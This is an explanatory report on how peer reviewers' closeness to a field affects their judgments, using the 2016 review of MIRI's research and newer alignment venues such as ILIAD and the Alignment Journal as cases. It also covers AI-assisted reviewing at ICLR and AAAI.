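| Better information | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Favour | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Severity | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Favour and severity | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

Better information widens the gap between the two scores but leaves their average unchanged, so researchers who compare only averages will miss the effect. A close reviewer's favour and severity can cancel out, leaving the same average as a distant reviewer's.

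### Severity

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned reviewers to research proposals at an American medical school. The school had invited ideas for research on diseases of the endocrine system, which produces the body's hormones, and received 150 short proposals, each by a single author. The organisers recruited 142 accomplished researchers from the school, only some of whom had published on these diseases, and gave each 15 proposals. Reviewers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was reading it.

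Boudreau and colleagues measured intellectual distance using the standard subject keywords that librarians attach to medical papers. They treated the keywords of each proposal and those of the evaluator's publications as two arrows, and measured the angle between them. Suppose a proposal is about insulin and sleep. An evaluator with four papers on insulin and three on sleep would have a similarity of 0.99 to it, where 1 is a perfect match. An evaluator with three papers on insulin and four on bone would have a similarity of 0.42.

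The evaluators closest to the work were the harshest. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most distant evaluators scored a proposal about 0.9 points higher than the closest, after adjusting for differences between proposals and for each evaluator's general leniency. This gap is about half the standard deviation that remains in the scores after the same adjustments. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 1.5 points.

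Boudreau and colleagues concluded that specialists penalize proposals close to their own work because they notice more about them, and most of what only specialists notice is bad. An idea's merits may be plain to everyone, while the problems in carrying it out are harder to see. Another possible explanation is that evaluators were marking down their rivals. If so, the penalty should have been unusually large for the closest work, or for close work that was also highly novel, but the researchers found neither pattern.

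This explanation is plausible, but nobody knew how good the proposals were, so the specialists may have been too harsh or the other evaluators too generous. The evaluators were also all successful medical researchers at one institution, so their expertise probably overlapped more than that of a logician and someone who trains neural networks.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (Gallo et al., 2016) reported a similar result. The harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best, according to Krisch's coverage in The Scientist.

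In *How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review*, Smith, Kennard and colleagues (2025) found that editors tend to side with the most negative reviewer when reviewers' differing viewpoints make a work's value uncertain, so one severe reviewer can have a large effect on a decision. If three reviewers give a paper 7, 7 and 4, the average is 6, but an editor who follows the harshest reviewer gets a 4.

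Reviewers also push one another toward lower scores. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators judged 97 projects and saw other evaluators' scores. They were more likely to lower their own score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. Whether the other evaluators worked in a similar field made no measurable difference. Criticism from someone in a distant field that doesn't fit the work may therefore be as persuasive as a specialist's well-founded criticism.

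### The separate penalty for novelty

Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators penalised very novel proposals. They measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. This penalty could offset the advantage an unfamiliar agenda would otherwise have with distant reviewers, who would miss many of its faults.

In Boudreau and colleagues' main model, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, but a little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth. The analysis used only the 689 evaluations of proposals from inside the university, because it required details about the applicants. A proposal that combines topics nobody has combined before may be muddled rather than original. The researchers couldn't assign novelty at random, and they accepted that highly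 novel proposals might actually be worse on average.

They found no sign that close evaluators penalised novelty less than distant ones did. A funder who replaces distant reviewers with specialists may therefore get more criticism without removing the penalty for novelty. This matters for an organisation like MIRI, which deliberately chose questions that fit no existing field.

### Information

Testing whether close reviewers choose better projects requires a measure of project quality. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, used later citations. She studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of working scientists score grant applications. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), describes a sample of almost 100,000 applications.

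Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would not separate the effect of closeness from that of quality. She therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary members. For example, two applicants might each have been cited by two members, both permanent for the first applicant and both temporary for the second. If the first applicant does better, the likely reason is that the members who cited their work have more influence.

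Li also needed to know the quality of applications that the NIH had rejected. Applicants for these large grants had often nearly finished the research before they applied, and they published it even if they were turned down. She matched applications to the resulting papers by their wording, and used only papers that came out too soon for the grant to have funded them.

Favouritism should help strong and weak applicants alike, while better information should help the strong and hurt the weak. Li found both effects. Each additional permanent committee member who had cited an applicant raised that applicant's chance of funding by 2.2% in the published version (3.1% in the draft). But committees were also better at identifying the strongest applications when they included close reviewers. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?*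 (2017), Li estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%.

That is a modest benefit, and Li writes that the benefits of expertise only "weakly dominate" the harms of bias, meaning that they are at least as large. A committee could also appear to have recognised quality by her measure when it had only favoured a large or fashionable subfield, because scientists in such subfields often cite one another.

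Li's draft also includes a model of how much bias a committee should tolerate. Suppose applications vary evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and the committee could spend the money on something else worth 60. An unbiased reviewer who can see each application's quality exactly recommends everything above 60. A reviewer who adds 20 points to work in their own area recommends everything above 40. Those applications average 70, so the committee still gains by following the advice. If the reviewer adds 50 points, they recommend everything above 10, the average falls to 55, and the committee should ignore them. But an impartial reviewer who couldn't tell the applications apart would be no help either, so a funder shouldn't dismiss a specialist just for having some bias.

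### Whether specialists agree with one another

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. They had predicted the opposite before the analysis. If knowing a subject only gave people a clearer view of the same underlying quality, specialists should agree with one another more than other reviewers do.

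The difference was modest, and the funders had matched reviewers to applications instead of assigning them at random, so the experts may have received applications that were harder to judge. But Gallo and colleagues also found no advantage for expertise. They checked whether pairs of reviewers scored an application on the same side of a possible funding threshold. Pairs with high and low expertise alike agreed on about 80% of the poorer applications and only about a third of the best ones. The more expert pairs also differed slightly more in their exact scores. In the medical school experiment, scores from close evaluators were as widely spread as scores from distant ones.

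These results don't contradict Li's. Suppose two distant reviewers both give a proposal a 7. One specialist notices a problem with the statistics and gives it a 5, while another notices a worse problem with the laboratory method and gives it a 3. The specialists disagree more, but each found an important fault that the distant reviewers missed. A funder who treats agreement as a sign of accuracy would wrongly trust the distant reviewers over the specialists.

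### Favour

In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) looked for favouritism at PLOS ONE, where reviewers have relatively little reason to show it. Its reviewers judge whether research is scientifically valid, not whether it is important or new. The journal accepts about 70% of submissions and doesn't limit how many it publishes, so a reviewer gains little by helping an ally or blocking a rival.

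They analyzed the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted in 2011 and 2012. They divided reviewers into those who had written a paper with one of the manuscript's authors, those who had written one with an author's co-author, and those with only more distant links. They compared reviewers of the same manuscript so that differences between manuscripts would not affect the result.

Reviewers closer to an author gave higher ratings, with each step of closeness adding about 0.11 points on a four-point scale from rejection to acceptance. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimate that an author's former co-author would recommend rejection 7% of the time, compared with 20% for the most distant reviewers.

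Reviewers who had not written with an author but shared a co-author with them were also slightly kinder than more distant reviewers, even though they had little to gain. The simplest explanation, that people help their friends, may therefore not be enough. Teplitskiy and colleagues concluded that scientists who are close in this network often belong to the same school of thought and share its views on what counts as valid research. In their example from geology, the numerical evidence for continental drift was widely known, but how much geologists trusted it depended on which part of the world they studied.

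The study suggests a school effect, but it has several limits. Reviewers could see the authors' names, and editors chose who reviewed what. Authors could also suggest reviewers, and they had nominated more than half of the former co-authors who reviewed their work, presumably because they expected a friendly reading. Closeness explained less than 1% of the variation in the scores that different reviewers gave the same manuscript. The researchers also had no independent measure of validity, so the close reviewers might have been right. Reviewers who use an unusual method may know that it works when others don't.

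Other researchers have found similar favouritism in funding decisions. In a Swedish competition for medical fellowships, reviewers gave applicants from their own institution an extra 0.22 points on a four-point scale. A second group found a 15% bonus in a later round of the same competition.

### Why closer reviewers can be both harsher and kinder

The three main studies measured different kinds of closeness under different conditions.

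| | Boudreau and colleagues | Li | Teplitskiy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A close reviewer | Works on similar topics | Has cited the applicant | Has written with an author, or with an author's co-author |
| Work under review | Early ideas | Grant applications | Finished papers |
| Authors' names | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Measure of quality | None | Later citations | None |
| Effect of closeness on success | Lower scores | Better chance of funding | Higher scores |

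People can know a subject thoroughly without belonging to the same school of thought. Suppose two neuroscientists have argued for years about whether findings in mice apply to people. They work on the same topics but have never written a paper together and have few colleagues in common. They are close by Boudreau and colleagues' measure but distant by Teplitskiy and colleagues'. Boudreau and colleagues' medical school experiment mostly captured the effect of knowing the subject, while Teplitskiy and colleagues' PLOS ONE study also captured loyalty to colleagues and their ideas.

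Li's measure of closeness lies somewhere in between, because scientists cite both work they build on and work they dispute. Only Li could test directly whether closer reviewers were better informed, because the other studies had no measure of quality.

Boudreau and colleagues suggest that hidden names may also help explain why their result differs from Li's. An evaluator who doesn't know who wrote a proposal can't knowingly help a friend, though they can still recognise their own school's ideas. But according to Teplitskiy and colleagues, experiments that hid authors' names have not consistently found even small effects, so the names may matter less than they seem to. Boudreau and colleagues also point out that NIH reviewers discuss applications together, while their own evaluators worked alone.

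Specialists may score an agenda's work more harshly than outsiders do if they have no stake in it, and more kindly if they helped build it. In both cases, they may be better than outsiders at telling its strong results from its weak ones. These studies therefore don't give funders a single correction to apply to every insider's score.

### The most optimistic adviser

Paul Christiano, the most optimistic of the technical advisers in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's research, had also thought about the subject the longest. Open Philanthropy thought his optimism might have come from a deeper understanding of it.

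Christiano's favourable view of MIRI's work could reflect partiality as easily as expertise, since he may have worked with MIRI and shared its view of which problems were important. People who spend years on a subject also tend to have found it promising from the start, so their optimism may have come before their expertise.

Christiano also had reason to be less generous, since he was developing an alternative approach based on machine learning. That makes simple loyalty to MIRI less likely, but a researcher can give up a group's methods and still think it is asking the right questions. If specialists usually notice more faults, his optimism carries more weight because it survived closer scrutiny. This is only a weak reason to trust him, since the average behaviour of 142 medical researchers is poor evidence of how strict one computer scientist was.

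Daniel Dewey had also worked with MIRI and studied its agenda at length, but he remained doubtful, so closeness to MIRI did not always lead to optimism. We also don't know how optimistic Christiano was. He was the most hopeful of four doubtful advisers, but he may still have had serious doubts, and because the published reviews are anonymous, readers can't check what he wrote about each paper.

Li's model suggests that if Christiano had some bias in MIRI's favour but could also tell its good results from its bad ones, a funder should discount his opinion but not ignore it.

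### A comparison that would separate understanding from outlook

Christiano could have given higher scores because he understood the work better or because he shared its outlook, and a high average doesn't distinguish between the two. Comparing the scores he gave to strong and weak results would be more useful.

The five results from 2016 allow a rough version of this test, because logical induction later won high praise from an outside expert and the delayed-feedback paper had gaps in its proof. If Christiano had rated logical induction much higher than other readers did, but rated the delayed-feedback paper no higher than they did, that would suggest better understanding. If he had rated both higher by the same amount, that would suggest a shared outlook. Open Philanthropy may be able to make part of this comparison, because Christiano and Dewey both reviewed logical induction, but it has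 not published those reviews. Five results would still be too few to settle the question.

A proper experiment would vary people's knowledge of an agenda without selecting those who already liked it. A funder could recruit 40 researchers with no ties to agent foundations, then randomly assign 20 to study it for three months and 20 to study a different agenda for the same time. Everyone would then score the same anonymous papers from both agendas, including some with planted errors.

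If studying an agenda gives reviewers better information, each group should catch more errors in papers from the agenda it studied, and the gap between its scores for sound and flawed papers should widen. If study mainly makes reviewers favour the agenda, their scores should rise even for papers with serious errors. If it mainly makes them harsher, their scores should fall for all the agenda's papers. Random assignment is essential because people who volunteer to spend months on an agenda probably like it already.

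An easier option is to ask people who know an agenda well but disagree about its value, such as its current researchers and those who have left it for another approach. If both groups rank the same results highest, loyalty probably isn't the reason. The two groups may still share habits of thought from working together, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than the experiment would provide.

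Planted errors test whether reviewers can judge technical merit. The organisers could test their judgment of progress by waiting a few years and seeing which results other researchers had built on. Citations would be a poor substitute, because researchers in a small agenda mostly cite one another. Neither test would show whether Christiano was right to be more hopeful about relevance, since that depends on what advanced AI turns out to be like.

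## Practices meant to reduce mismatched judgments

Experiments like these would take months or years, and conferences and funders have to judge papers and proposals in the meantime. Several practices might help reviewers judge work by the question its authors asked, though there is little evidence for most of them.

### Scoring merit, progress and relevance separately

A reviewer who gives a single overall score has to decide how much each quality counts. Combining different qualities into one number is called commensuration, and reviewers who do it unfairly or inconsistently introduce commensuration bias.

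Suppose Rao and Lind both give the invented paper on successor programs 8 out of 10 for technical merit, 7 for progress on its own agenda and 3 for relevance to AI risk. Rao weights relevance at 60% and the other two at 20% each, for an overall score of 4.8. Lind weights merit at 50%, progress at 40% and relevance at 10%, for an overall score of 7.1. An area chair who saw only the overall scores would think the two disagreed about the paper, but they disagree only about how much each criterion should count.

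If the chair has the separate scores, the conference can apply the same weights to everyone. Equal weights would give the paper a 6 from both reviewers. The organisers can choose the weights once and in public, or estimate them from past reviews by finding the formula that best predicts reviewers' overall scores from their separate ones. Using that formula would treat papers consistently, but it would preserve any prejudice that most reviewers share. If nearly all of them mark papers down for having no experiments, those papers will score lower under the formula too.

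Separate scores don't help if a reviewer's opinion on one question affects the others. Someone who considers an agenda pointless may not check whether a paper advances it. Open Philanthropy tried to prevent this in 2016 by telling its advisers to assume that the obstacle MIRI described was real before they rated progress. But nobody knows what the same advisers would have written without this instruction, and it only works for advisers who understand the obstacle.

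### Recording the authors' predictions

Before any reviews arrive, authors can write down how they expect reviewers to react. This doesn't change the reviews, but it may stop a funder from reading too much into them. Nate Soares did this in 2016. His numerical forecasts were no better than guesswork, but his written comments anticipated several of the reviewers' complaints.

Written objections are probably more useful than probabilities. Suppose researchers give a funder a sealed list of five objections they expect, with an answer to each, and the reviewers then raise eight objections, four of which are on the list. The funder can check whether the prepared answers hold up and spend most of its time on the four that weren't listed. The gaps in the delayed-feedback proof would have been among the unlisted objections, because Soares had not expected them.

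Reviewers should not see the authors' list of predicted criticisms beforehand, since they might repeat it. The funder should also ask the authors which criticisms they would accept as serious, because anyone with a worthless idea can correctly predict that reviewers will dislike it. If an author can't name a damaging criticism, no review could count against the prediction. The 2016 review is also only one case.

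### Restating the authors' view

A reviewer can also explain the paper's aim to its authors and correct the explanation until they accept it. This catches misunderstandings that neither side has noticed. Daniel Dewey's written account of MIRI's views exposed many such misunderstandings in 2016, but he remained doubtful after the corrections, so this practice may only clarify what two people disagree about.

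Conferences could use a simpler version. Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025 showing authors each review in two parts, according to a planning post from the peer-reviewed Alignment Journal. Authors would first read the reviewer's summary, praise and questions, and rate how well the reviewer had understood the paper. Only then would they see the criticisms and the score, so they could not use the rating to retaliate for a low score. The journal's organisers found this interesting but thought it would create too much work for a new journal.

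For the second issue of the Proceedings of ILIAD, a publication linked to an alignment conference, one reviewer of each accepted paper wrote a public "reviewer abstract" telling potential readers what the paper does, how it relates to earlier work and where it is weak. The authors had to accept the text but could ask for changes. The organisers had worried about quarrels, but the Alignment Journal reports that there were very few.

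One of these abstracts is about a paper by Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI's agent foundations team. Demski studied updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. He wanted to know when an agent using this theory would have no reason to rewrite itself to use another. His reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, explains that in certain fair decision problems the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, provided it trusts itself to follow its own advice. A second theorem gives conditions that justify this trust.

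Herrmann warns that readers hoping for new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic", because the paper's contribution is to clarify some concepts by formalising them. He treats the easy proofs as a feature of this kind of paper, and criticises it instead for theorems that depend on strong assumptions and a framework that suits this theory better than its rivals. In 2016, an external reviewer had treated easy proofs as a reason to dismiss a MIRI paper.

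Reviewers write these abstracts only for accepted papers, which is too late to help a paper that was misunderstood and rejected. An editor could ask reviewers to restate the paper before the decision. Authors might then reject an accurate restatement because it made their work look thin, so the editor would need the power to approve one over their objections.

### Replies from authors

Conference authors usually correct a reviewer by replying to the review, but how often scores change afterwards is a poor measure of how many mismatched judgments the replies correct. A reviewer may raise a score because the reply cleared up a mistake, because the authors promised another experiment, or, as NeurIPS noticed in 2025, just to end an argument. Another reviewer may accept the correction without changing the score. Organisers would learn more by asking reviewers why they changed their scores and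 having someone else compare each reply with the original complaint.

A mismatched reviewer can help eliminate a paper before its authors have a chance to respond. AAAI, a large conference covering all of artificial intelligence, gave alignment a separate track at its 2026 meeting. AAAI scheduled the first round of rejections for 12 September 2025 and the period for authors' feedback for 7 to 13 October.

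An author's reply, even a prompt one, arrives after the reviewer has committed to an opinion. The organisers of the Alignment Journal suspect that reviewers tend to repeat their first report, because rewriting it takes more work and means openly admitting a change of mind. They plan to let reviewers ask the authors questions before writing a full report, so that nobody spends days building on a misconception. At the second ILIAD conference, they found that first reports arrived promptly but reviewers were slower to respond to the authors afterwards. They could not tell how much of the difference was due to the conference deadline.

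### Judging work by its own discipline's standards

On some grant panels that cover several disciplines, members customarily judge each proposal by the standards of its own field. A historian, for example, does not mark an economist down for ignoring the archives. This practice is aimed more directly at mismatched judgments than the others in this section.

Judging a proposal by the standards of its own field works best when those standards are settled. Alignment research draws on machine learning, philosophy, decision theory and game theory, and the Alignment Journal says it has few settled conventions about method. A panel would often have to decide first which field a proposal belonged to, as with MIRI's delayed-feedback paper. It could ask the applicants, but then they could choose whichever standard was easiest to meet.

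The custom also doesn't show a panel how to choose between fields. A theory proposal that gets a 9 from theorists isn't necessarily a better use of the money than a detection project that gets an 8 from people who train models, because the theorists may be more generous scorers. The panel still has to compare the two projects' relevance. The custom has a good rationale, but so far it has no record of success in alignment research.

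### The Alignment Forum and the Proceedings of ILIAD

A more ambitious remedy is to create a venue where reviewers already take the questions seriously. The Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, opened in 2018. Its founders explained that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but they thought an online forum could provide faster and more comprehensive peer review (quoted in a wiki entry about the site, Pablo 2022).

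The forum is fast, but the Alignment Journal says that informal online review often lacks expert depth except for the most popular work, and that universities give experts little credit for providing it. The journal's organisers have an interest in finding fault with the alternatives, but the complaint is plausible because forum readers choose what to comment on and can skip a post if they find its question pointless. Getting no reviews may therefore be a bigger problem for forum authors than getting mismatched ones.

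For the first issue of the Proceedings of ILIAD, a conference for mathematical alignment research, the organisers had each person who submitted a paper review two other submissions, chosen at random. As a result, people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers also found it harder than expected to keep a consistent standard, and the issue took more than eight months to produce. It contained nine papers from the first conference, which about 120 people attended in August and September 2024.

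An interest in alignment does not qualify someone to review every alignment paper. A decision theorist and a specialist in the statistics of neural networks could both attend ILIAD and still have little idea what makes each other's papers good.

Better matching of reviewers to proposals can help, at least in astronomy. Peer Review Congress' *Organizers and Advisory Board* describes a machine-learning system that assigns reviewers to proposals for observing time on the ALMA telescope. With this system, the share of reviewers who called themselves experts on their assigned proposals rose from 45% to 65%, and the share who called themselves non-experts fell from 10% to 5%. The figures are self-reported and come from comparing reviews from two different years. They don't show whether the experts made better decisions, and an expert in the right subject can still judge a proposal by the wrong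 standard.

For its second issue, linked to a conference in August 2025, ILIAD's organisers planned to finish reviews within two months, post submissions publicly during review and consider unsolicited reviews. They offered about $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the reviewer abstract, whatever the verdict. This came to roughly $850 per paper. When the Alignment Journal described the scheme, the organisers had not yet paid reviewers or asked them about the payments, so it was too early to tell whether the payments had helped.

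A discussion of the Proceedings of ILIAD set out a sensible rule for unfamiliar subjects. A paper would usually be considered if its topic was worth studying and no other venue could review it substantially better. The rule favored an imperfect review over none, and reviewers could say in the public abstract how unsure they were.

### What the Alignment Journal accepts

The Alignment Journal, a sister project of ILIAD, is a permanent version of the same idea. In early September 2026 it was beginning to invite selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It had rules and editors by then, but no record of decisions to evaluate.

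According to the Alignment Journal, a paper's main claim should still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The claim could be a theorem, a formal framework or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The invented paper on successor programs would fit easily. The journal also wants more negative results, including counterexamples and failed attempts to formalise an idea, as long as the authors can explain the failure, so MIRI's coin game would have a better chance there than at NeurIPS.

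Experimental researchers may have the opposite problem. Editors will reject three kinds of paper without review: benchmarks, tests of model capabilities that make no theoretical or conceptual advance, and methods of attacking or defending a model that don't engage with theory. Rao's work on catching models that conceal their behaviour could fall into one of these groups. Since the rules are public and other conferences welcome such papers, rejected researchers would lose little more than the time spent submitting.

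The journal's editors will also reject essays about a research agenda if they lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Richard Ngo and his co-authors would probably still have to show that their paper on deep learning was more than informed speculation, though they could do so without adding a new method.

Accepted papers have to meet three criteria: correctness, insight and value. Correctness includes giving serious caveats enough prominence, for example by putting them in the abstract. Insight means advancing a principled understanding of intelligent systems, which a paper can do by explaining or combining existing ideas. Value means the paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

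These criteria resemble technical merit, progress and relevance. But relevance concerns how much the work would reduce the risk from AI, while the journal measures value by what researchers need to read, so an editor can accept a paper without forecasting what AI will become. The words "at least some" also help unfamiliar agendas, because a few keen readers are enough, just as one champion can be enough for a grant. However, a small group of researchers who always admire each other's work could also meet that criterion.

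Eight senior editors have authority over the journal's scholarly decisions. They include Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate who looks for provable guarantees about agents, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads an alignment group at MIT. Andrew Saxe works on theoretical neuroscience and the theory of deep learning, and Benjamin Van Roy studies reinforcement learning at Stanford and Google DeepMind. The senior editors will usually ask an action editor, whose role is much like that of a conference's area chair, to handle each paper. Paul Christiano, one of the four technical advisers in the 2016 review, belongs to a separate advisory board that doesn't normally make decisions about papers.

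The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave additional support.

### How the journal finds and pays reviewers

Authors may suggest reviewers to the Alignment Journal, but its editors will typically invite no more than one of them. The journal also plans to list papers under review on its website so that researchers can nominate themselves. These volunteers will probably read the paper carefully, but they may already like its agenda. The journal's plans argue that this bias is probably much smaller than the bias of reviewers suggested by authors. That may be right, given how many of the friendly reviewers at PLOS ONE were suggested by authors.

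The Alignment Journal's organisers are also developing a tool that uses language models to find reviewers. Many existing tools rely partly on citations to learn which subjects are related. If two groups study the same problem in different vocabularies and never cite each other, these tools may treat their work as unrelated. The organisers hope that a language model could recognise the shared problem and suggest that one group review the other. This would be a good way to find reviewers who understand a question but have no loyalty to the people asking it. So far, the organisers' only evidence is some encouraging anecdotes.

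They have published a possible payment schedule, which they expect to adjust:

- $100 plus $20 per page, not counting appendices
- double that amount for an excellent review
- $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

Under the Alignment Journal's pay schedule, an ordinary review of a 20-page paper, finished two weeks early, would earn $700. An excellent review that took the full four weeks would earn $1,000, so the schedule rewards reviewers who take the time to understand an unfamiliar argument. But base pay depends only on length. A short paper built on an unfamiliar framework may take much longer to review than a long one with familiar experiments, yet its reviewer would receive less base pay. The journal mentions that it might take difficulty into account.

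Some people can't accept the money, including most staff of government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The journal plans to let them direct it to a charity, though it admits this is a weaker incentive.

### Whether insiders would be too lenient

A specialist journal may replace hostile outside reviewers with specialists who are too lenient. These reviewers will often know the authors and share their assumptions, like the friendlier reviewers at PLOS ONE, and may also expect those authors to review their work in return.

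The harsher specialists in the medical school experiment did not know whose proposals they were reading. The Alignment Journal can't recreate those conditions because it requires authors to post a preprint under their own names. Its organisers also think hiding authors' identities is hopeless now that language models can help people guess them. The journal can still look for reviewers who know the subject but are outside the authors' circle, and it intends to rely heavily on people from neighbouring disciplines.

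The Alignment Journal will keep reviewers anonymous during the review and, if it accepts the paper, publish their names by default. This could make reviewers stricter, because they don't want their names attached to a bad paper. It could also lead them to soften their criticism of a paper they expect to be accepted, because the authors will find out who wrote it. The journal concedes that a reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected without anyone learning who did it.

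A funder can infer less about a paper's quality from its acceptance if the journal is lenient. Suppose half of all submissions are good. If one journal accepts 60% of the good papers and 10% of the poor ones, about 86% of its accepted papers will be good. If a second journal accepts 80% of the good papers and 50% of the poor ones, only about 62% will be. Researchers would prefer the second journal whether their papers were good or poor, but a funder would learn very little from its acceptances.

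Reviewer abstracts may reduce the harm from mismatched judgments, because a funder can read the reviewer's caveats instead of relying on the journal's decision to accept the paper. Herrmann's abstract shows that a reviewer can sympathise with a paper's aims and still list its weaknesses. But the organisers picked it as an example, so it may not be typical, and readers of accepted papers can't see how the journal treated the other submissions.

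### AI assistance for reviewers

The best experimental evidence comes from ICLR 2025, which tested AI feedback on reviews. According to the Alignment Journal, a software agent checked more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews for vague comments, criticisms that the paper had already answered and unprofessional language, then privately sent suggestions to the reviewers before authors saw the reviews. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions. Blinded evaluators preferred the revised review 89% of the time. Reviewers in the feedback group also wrote longer and more substantive comments in discussions with authors.

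Feedback like this could correct some mismatched judgments. When a reviewer recommended a standard method for MIRI's delayed-feedback problem, an AI assistant might have pointed the reviewer to the passage explaining why such methods fail. But Rao's complaint that the successor paper had no experiments would pass all three checks, because it is specific, polite and true.

The reported results don't show whether reviewers became better at judging unfamiliar work. Evaluators might well prefer a clear and detailed review that still applies the wrong standard. ICLR's design could test this if the organisers also checked whether each criticism bears on the question the authors were trying to answer, and compared the scores of conceptual papers with and without the feedback.

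For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave all 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track one review written entirely by AI, with no score or recommendation. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews were worse at keeping minor issues in proportion and made more technical errors of their own. Only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

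In written comments, respondents complained most often that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Human reviewers are also most likely to apply the wrong standard on these criteria. An AI reviewer might therefore have found the gaps in MIRI's proof but been little help in deciding whether the proof was worth having. The survey measured opinions of the AI reviews. Every paper received one, so AAAI had no comparison group to show how the reviews affected decisions.

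The AAAI pilot also included a test on planted errors. Researchers used a language model to insert mistakes into 120 papers from the previous year's conference, producing 783 altered versions. The full system's detection rate was on average 21 percentage points higher than that of a single prompt to a language model. The Alignment Journal could test whether its reviewers are lenient by giving similarly altered papers to insiders and outside specialists and comparing how many errors each group catches.

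Agreement with human reviewers is a less useful test of AI reviewers. The Unjournal commissions public evaluations of research. In its very preliminary results, from 33 to 45 comparisons, the strongest models' overall ratings matched human ratings about as closely as human ratings matched each other. A model that matches typical reviewers this closely would probably reproduce their mismatched judgments too.

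ICML has been more cautious. For 2026 it offered reviewers and authors a choice between banning language models from the review and allowing them for understanding the paper and polishing the review, but not for evaluation. The second option could help a reviewer struggling with an unfamiliar paper, though the existence of the policy isn't evidence that it does.

Allen-Zhu and Xu suggested in 2025 that AI should settle disputes between authors and reviewers. They argue that current models can do this reliably because following a debate is easier than writing a review, and they support this with experiments on one paper that ICLR rejected. The Alignment Journal considers the idea more promising for factual disputes than for arguments about a paper's importance. Whether a criticism addresses the authors' question is closer to a factual matter, so an AI arbitrator may be better at spotting mismatches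 than at settling honest disagreements about relevance, though experiments on a single paper can't establish this.

The Alignment Journal plans to let everyone use AI freely, but to require reviewers to disclose any use of it and hold them responsible for what they write. It may also provide reports from a specialised service, at about $30 each. Reviewers would see these only after submitting their own, so that the reports don't shape their first impression.

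### How well each practice is supported

In the table, "case" means someone tried the practice and reported what happened, but without a comparison that could show its effect on mismatched judgments. "Rationale" means the support for the practice is mainly an argument.

| Practice | Error it targets | Where people have tried it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for merit, progress and relevance | Inconsistent weighting, and doubts about relevance lowering other scores | Open Philanthropy's 2016 review | Case |
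| Authors' predictions | Treating an expected complaint as a surprise | Soares's forecasts in 2016 | Case |
| Restating the authors' view | Unnoticed misunderstandings | Dewey's discussions with MIRI; in part, ILIAD's reviewer abstracts | Case |
| Author replies | Misunderstandings in a finished review | Most large machine-learning conferences | Case |
| The discipline's own standards | Standards borrowed from another field | Some multidisciplinary grant panels | Rationale |
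| Better matching | Reviewers outside their expertise | ALMA's telescope proposals | Case, outside alignment |
| Paying reviewers | Hurried or careless reading | ILIAD's second issue | Rationale |
| A specialist venue | Reviewers who don't take the question seriously | ILIAD; the Alignment Journal | Case for ILIAD, rationale for the journal |
| AI feedback on draft reviews | Vague comments and criticisms already answered | ICLR 2025 | Experiment, but not on unfamiliar work |
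| A separate AI review | Missed technical errors | AAAI's 2026 conference | Case, with a large survey |
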